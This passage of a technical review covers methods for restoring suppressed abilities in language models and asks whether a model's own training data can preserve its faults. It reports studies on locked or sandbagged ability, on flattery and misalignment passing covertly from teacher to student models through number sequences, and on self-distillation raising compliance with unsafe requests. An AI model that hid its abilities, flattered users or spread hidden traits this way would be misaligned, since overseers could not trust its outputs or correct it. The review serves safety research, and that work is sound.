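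The size of the advantage is less certain. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by its performance on the new task alone. When Joshi and colleagues instead limited the damage to other abilities, SFT and SDFT performed about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On science questions, the advantage also grew with model size. SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3B model, which was not good enough at learning from examples in its prompt, but beat SFT by four points with a 7B model and by seven with a 14B model.

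This dependence on the prompt could be a problem for suppressed behaviour. Greenblatt and colleagues found that up to ten worked examples in the prompt did not unlock their models' mathematical ability. SDFT gives the copy a solution to the same problem, so the copy could reach the right answer by following that solution while the ability stayed locked. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test locked models, so it is unclear whether training on such answers would restore the ability. They did find it difficult to get a model to start reasoning before it answers.

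SDFT also took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. The student sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", even though its prompt contained no such text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens of each answer mostly prevented this.

### Filling the gaps in an expert's solution

Human experts often leave out steps that a model needs. A solution might say "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" and give only the result. Mendes and colleagues developed a method that expands such solutions before training. Two copies of the model write the new version together, and only one of them has the expert's solution in its prompt:

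1. The copy without the solution proposes the next token.
2. The copy with the solution computes how likely it would have been to write that token.
3. If this probability is above a fixed threshold, the token stays. Otherwise, the copy with the solution writes a different one.
4. The two copies repeat the process until the answer is complete.

The researchers call this a mixed-policy rollout. The copy without the solution writes as much as it can, so the result keeps more of the model's usual style, including checking its work. The copy with the solution takes over when the reasoning departs too far from the expert's solution.

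A model that knows the result can still force its reasoning to reach it. In one example, it ignored an inconvenient part of a number so that the answer would come out right. Ordinary SFT would teach the student to imitate such tricks. Mendes and colleagues therefore introduced a further copy of the model, whose prompt contains only a list of the key results in the solution. This copy tends to jump from one result to the next without justifying the steps. For each token, the training loss is

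KL(student ‖ copy with full solution) − γ · KL(student ‖ copy with results only)

where γ is between 0 and 1. The loss draws the student towards reasoning that the full solution makes likely and away from text that the bare results make likely.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 417 competition problems and two Qwen3 reasoning models on 669 olympiad proofs. Across their tests, the method raised pass@128 by up to 31%. Training directly on the experts' solutions and using GRPO on the same problems each made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse than before. After direct training, the model did extremely well on the training problems, which suggests it had learned shortcuts that did not work elsewhere.

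Mixed-policy rollouts improved the results for Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length. When that model wrote with the solution in its prompt, it often referred to the solution and corrected itself less. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mixed-policy rollouts worked slightly worse than having the copy with the solution in its prompt write the whole answer. Careful prompting and the special loss seem to have been enough for that model.

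This approach seems most useful for a behaviour that developers can demonstrate but cannot check automatically. The olympiad proofs had no final answer for a program to check, so ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers was impossible. However, experts are expensive, and Mendes and colleagues say a single high-quality solution could cost more than $1,000.

### Projection sampling

Karan and colleagues go further and search for a version of the expert's solution that the model might have written without help. Let p(y) be the probability that the unassisted model gives to solution y. Their target distribution keeps only solutions that are equivalent to the expert's, and gives each one a probability proportional to p(y). Rejection sampling would produce the same distribution if the model could find such solutions by itself. Projection sampling approximates it even when the model almost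 never does:

1. With the expert's solution in its prompt, the model writes the first part of a new solution.
2. The algorithm cuts this draft at a random point, and the model writes a different ending with the expert's solution still in its prompt.
3. The algorithm decides whether to keep the old ending or the new one.
4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another part to the draft, and the algorithm repeats the second and third steps.

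Let q be the probability of a draft when the expert's solution is in the prompt. The algorithm accepts the new draft with probability

min(1, [p(new) / p(old)] × [q(old) / q(new)])

Suppose a new ending is three times as probable as the old one without the expert's solution in the prompt, and twice as probable with it. The ratio is 1.5, so the algorithm always accepts the new ending. If the new ending is as probable as the old one without the solution but four times as probable with it, the algorithm accepts it a quarter of the time. The rule therefore favours text that the model would write even without the solution.

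The researchers then used ordinary SFT on the finished drafts. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on the new task, followed by average accuracy on other tests. The chemistry and medicine columns are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the mathematics column is for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Training | Chemistry | Mathematics | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.3 / 60.3 | 31.5 / 42.2 | 35.3 / 60.3 |
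| SFT on expert solutions | 61.8 / 52.0 | 24.3 / 38.9 | 44.8 / 35.3 |
| SFT on a single rewrite | 61.3 / 55.8 | not tested | 45.7 / 51.2 |
| Self-distillation | 61.8 / 56.8 | 26.7 / 40.4 | 46.6 / 50.1 |
| GRPO | not tested | 45.7 / 41.4 | not tested |
| Projection sampling, then SFT | 66.0 / 58.6 | 49.5 / 42.0 | 45.8 / 51.6 |
| Projection sampling, SFT, then GRPO | not tested | 54.5 / 43.0 | not tested |

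The figure of 60.3 is the average of the five scores Karan and colleagues list for the untrained 7B model, although they print the average as 59.7.

Projection sampling clearly did better in chemistry and mathematics. In medicine, a single rewrite did almost as well, and every method lowered the model's scores on other tests by at least eight points. A developer could therefore try a simple rewrite first. The mathematics results also support using outside data before reinforcement learning, since GRPO reached 54.5% after projection sampling and SFT but 45.7% without them.

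The rewritten solutions have to suit the model that will train on them. When Karan and colleagues trained a Qwen model on solutions they had rewritten for an Olmo model, it did much worse than with any of the other methods. The gains therefore don't come only from clearer or more detailed solutions.

The method also has practical limits. Karan and colleagues rely on the prompt to keep each draft faithful to the expert's solution, so mistakes could remain when nobody checks the result. For a solution of the maximum length they allowed, 1,856 tokens, the model generates about 150,000 tokens or more by their formula. The developer has to do this only once per solution, so the total computation may be reasonable for a few demonstrations but high for thousands.

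### A teacher with the solution can discourage self-correction

A reasoning model often writes "wait" or "let me check" after a doubtful step. A copy of the model that already has the solution has less need to do so, and training the student to match that copy can weaken a useful habit. Suppose the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.2 after such a step, and the copy gives it 0.02. On-policy distillation then gives the word a reward of −2.3, even if checking the step would have revealed a mistake.

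In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this problem in five Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models. Self-distillation with solutions in the teacher's prompt reduced accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 17% in relative terms (for example, from 60% to about 50%). The loss was larger when the teacher had more information that the student lacked, and when the models were allowed to write long answers. After this training, the models wrote fewer phrases that expressed doubt, checked a step or changed direction, even after the researchers accounted for answer length.

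On-policy distillation from a larger teacher improved the students, but adding the solution to the teacher's prompt reversed the gains. The harm therefore seems to come from the information in the prompt rather than from on-policy distillation in general.

Shenfeld and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT reduced the model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average answer from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and reduced the average answer only to 4,180 tokens. The two studies are compatible, because medical questions may depend less on long chains of self-correction than competition problems do. Training on short answers with SDFT may still weaken reasoning somewhat, but much less than SFT does.

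The answer-length limit could also explain why Mendes and colleagues found improvements in reasoning models. They reported that their trained models matched the originals with about half as many tokens, but they compared the models under limits of 512 to 4,096 tokens, and more direct reasoning is an advantage when the limit is short. Kaur and colleagues found the most harm with long answers, so a developer should test a restored reasoning model at the length she expects it to use.

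### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on whether the developer has a reliable check, good demonstrations, or a checkpoint from before the suppression. No study in this literature compares all these methods on the same suppressed behaviour, so the ranking in the table is a judgement based on separate experiments. The checkpoint ranks first because it is nearly the same model and already shows the behaviour in its own style.

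| Reliable check | Good demonstrations | Earlier checkpoint | What to try first | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes | On-policy distillation from the checkpoint, or SFT on its answers | The model may lose later improvements in the same subject |
| Yes | Yes | No | Brief SFT on a few demonstrations, then expert iteration or reinforcement learning | Too much imitation may make the best answers rarer |
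| Yes | No | No | Expert iteration or reinforcement learning, with a few mediocre examples first if successes are rare | The model may never succeed, or may learn answers that only pass the check |
| No | Yes | No | SFT on a few demonstrations at a low learning rate, then on rewritten versions if other abilities suffer | The model may copy the style only, or correct itself less |
| No | No | No | SFT on the best examples available | A low score may reflect the examples, not the model's ability |

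## Can a model's own data preserve the fault it is meant to repair?

Self-generated data suit a model because they reflect its habits, but those habits may include the one a developer wants to remove. Suppose a model has stopped writing good programs and also flatters its users. The developer samples answers, keeps those whose programs pass the tests and trains the model on them. Even perfectly accurate tests measure only whether the programs work, so any flattery around a working program stays in the training data.

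Let g be the share of all answers that contain the fault, a the share of those that pass, and b the share of the other answers that pass. The share of the training data that contains the fault is then

ga / (ga + (1 − g)b)

If answers with the fault pass as often as those without it, a equals b and the share stays at g. As an invented example, suppose 20% of answers contain flattery, and 70% of those pass, compared with 50% of the others. Flattering answers then make up 26% of the training data. If the model reproduced its training mixture exactly in each round, their share would reach 57% after five rounds.

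The developer could add a second check for flattery, but only if she knew to look for it. Research on subliminal learning suggests that even removing every visible sign of a trait from the data may not be enough.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. In their main experiment, they gave a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling it that it loved owls. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, and trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the owl prompt. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.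 The experiment also had a control student, which was trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference for owls.

A teacher fine-tuned to behave badly in general also passed this misalignment to its students through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that transmission in these experiments required the teacher and student to share a base model or behave very similarly.

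Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that start from the same weights. If the student takes a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data at all, it can't move away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's own training loss. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose one small training step on a loss L gave the teacher its trait, changing its weights by Δ = −ε∇L, where ε is the learning rate. Let J be the matrix that turns a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the model's outputs on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs there have changed by JΔ. A student that reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's moves its weights by αJᵀJΔ, where α is its own learning rate. Its loss L therefore changes by about

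∇L · αJᵀJΔ = −(α/ε) ‖JΔ‖²

This is never positive, and it is negative whenever the trait has changed the teacher's outputs on the number prompts. A student with a different base model would have a different J, so the result could have either sign.

The theorem doesn't specify how large the effect will be or directly cover the owl teacher, whose preference came from a prompt rather than a change to its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for that case. In its experiments, the system prompt acted much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and the student learned a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, its students hardly acquired the trait. A vector taken from Qwen or OLMo helped to predict numbers generated by the same model,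 but OLMo's vector made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. This would explain why traits seldom pass between unrelated models.

### Replications and limits

Other laboratories have reproduced the effect, though not consistently. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it to politicians. Donald Trump appeared in about 78% of one Qwen student's answers, compared with 0.06% of the control student's. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. A simple classifier trained to distinguish one teacher's numbers from the control's did barely better than chance, so a developer who inspected the numbers would probably have found nothing wrong.

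Ordinary sentences can carry a trait too. Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase sentences while prompted to love an animal, and discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Training another copy on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, but had little or no effect for three other animals. The increase for dolphins was almost as large when the sentences insulted dolphins. Having a faulty model rewrite outside solutions in its own words protects its other abilities, but may therefore also add the model's traits to data that did not contain them.

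The risk may be smaller than the headline figures suggest, because the effect seems to depend on LoRA. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of LoRA's added weights, which sets how many independent directions they can use. A Qwen student's preference for wolves was 8.9% before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32 and 10.3% after training at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training. But many of the repair experiments used LoRA, so a developer who copies them may train at a rank where the effect occurs.

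The other limit is that the trait may appear only in contexts similar to training. When Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt used in training, the student that had chosen wolves 50.4% of the time chose them 12.9% of the time. This makes the trait weaker in practice but easier to miss in a test. Vo and colleagues passed an owl preference through ten generations of students, each trained on numbers its predecessor generated. With the usual system prompt, 55.6% of answers mentioned owls in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. With an empty system prompt, no answer from the tenth generation mentioned owls, although the students' activations still showed a shift in the teacher's direction.

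### Does the fault fade or grow over repeated rounds?

The student began without the trait in all of these experiments, so the results apply most directly when a developer has trained a fault out of a model and then uses the faulty version's answers to restore the model's abilities. If a developer instead trains a faulty model on its own current answers, the model already has the fault, and the training may leave it in place.

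Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows stronger when models are repeatedly trained on earlier models' answers. They gave a model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or misalignment, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers, and repeated this for many rounds using each new model's answers. The traits mostly faded or stayed level. In a version that used documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed a clear increase. Strengthened traits usually came with less coherent text, and one model that had learned superstitious optimism ended up writing little except lucky emojis. With enough data, however, a trait could survive for at least 20 rounds, and this suggests that training a model on its own answers is a poor way to remove a fault.

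Traits grew more reliably when Roe and colleagues used DPO to make each model favour the previous model's answers over the original model's, continuing from the latest weights each round. Starting every round from the original model mostly prevented the growth. The researchers suggest that a habit of underperforming on tests could grow in the same way if graders reward cautious answers, but they did not test this.

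Self-distillation can also produce a fault that the model did not show at first. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, started with models that refused a small set of harmful requests or answered them safely. The teacher was the same model as the student but had a short, harmless remark in its prompt, and each updated student became the next teacher. On a separate test of unsafe requests, Qwen3 14B's compliance rose from 31% to 97% when the teacher wrote the training answers, and rose less when the student wrote them. Scores for mathematics and instruction following held up, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the rise in compliance.

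Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not have this effect in the researchers' preliminary tests, which is reassuring for someone who wants to restore an ability such as programming. Roe and colleagues' imitation experiments began each round from the original model, whereas here, as in the DPO runs, changes could build up in the same weights. This may explain why the results differ.

### Can unfiltered self-training repair a misaligned model?

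In 2026, a small, unreviewed student project at Stanford University tested whether training on a model's own answers could repair emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The students first trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, using a LoRA adapter that could add only a single direction to one layer. They then applied simple self-distillation. In each of ten rounds, the model answered 1,024 prompts from the medical dataset and trained on all of its answers, with no reward and no judgement from a human or another model.

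The students measured the result by sampling 50 answers to each of eight general questions and having GPT-4o grade them. They repeated the experiment after merging the fault into the model's weights at two strengths and training a new adapter on top.

| Starting model | Misaligned answers before | After ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original adapter, tested at five times its strength | 17.5% | 13.5% |
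| Fault merged at normal strength | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Fault merged at five times normal strength | 15.2% | 19.0% |

The first row shows a relative reduction of 23%. As a control, the students rotated the adapter's direction by the same angle, 14 degrees, in three random ways. The rate stayed between 16.5% and 17.5%, which suggests that self-training did more than disturb the fault at random. But 17.5% and 13.5% are 70 and 54 answers out of 400. Even if the answers were independent, a gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in ten, and the students ran each condition only once. The increase in the last row could also be noise.

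They attribute the improvement to the sampling settings, which they say worked as a filter. At each step, the model could choose only from its 20 most probable tokens, and among these only from the top ones that together held 80% of the probability. If a good continuation has a probability of 0.85 and a harmful one 0.10, the sampler never picks the harmful one, so training makes it rarer. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.40, both remain, and training can reinforce the harmful one. The students checked this with a question about historical dinner guests. In the milder model, the dictators' names they tracked had 0.23% of the probability for the first word, compared with 35.5% for the names of more admirable people. In the more severe model, the shares were 1.58% and 12.2%.

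On this account, self-training can remove a fault that is still improbable at each step, but it may preserve or strengthen one that has become common. The students did reduce the milder model's misaligned answers to 0.5% by multiplying the strength of the new adapter by 20 during the test. They measured only alignment and coherence, so this may have made the model worse in other ways. The project covered one model and one harmful dataset, and at best suggests that unfiltered self-training partly repairs a fault.

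### Choosing and checking the data

Demonstrations from an unrelated model are less likely to carry the fault by this route, but their style can damage other abilities, and they may openly display the other model's faults. A close relative of the student is a less certain choice. Blank and colleagues found that vectors from two OLMo models, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length, each helped to predict the other's text. The similarity that helps a relative's answers preserve the student's abilities may therefore also allow a trait to pass. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass even between different models when the prompts cover many subjects. Gisler and colleagues point out that the text in an earlier report of such transfer still contained hints of the trait.

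The most direct evidence on repair favours the model's own data. In the experiment where about 320 earlier answers from the faulty version of a model restored its abilities, little of the bad behaviour came back. Subliminal transfer is therefore a reason to use an effective repair cautiously rather than give it up. Most of the transfer experiments used animal preferences, and none of the studies tried to repair a fault that reinforcement learning had produced.

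The paper on that repair suggests using few unique answers and repeating them for 10 to 100 epochs, which leaves less text that could carry a trait, but it does not test this. This approach could make the repair less durable, since Sheikh's model trained on repeated solutions lost more of its ability in later training.

If the developer has answers from before the fault arose, she can avoid much of the problem. The closest evidence is Roe and colleagues' finding that restarting from the original model mostly stopped traits from growing. Gisler and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each piece of data and testing that model directly, because inspecting the text may reveal nothing.

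She should also test the repaired model for the fault on prompts she did not use in training. The results with altered system prompts suggest repeating the test under several system prompts, including the one used in training and the one users will have. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire both its teacher's traits and similar ones, so a developer worried about flattery might also check whether the model now agrees too readily with false claims.
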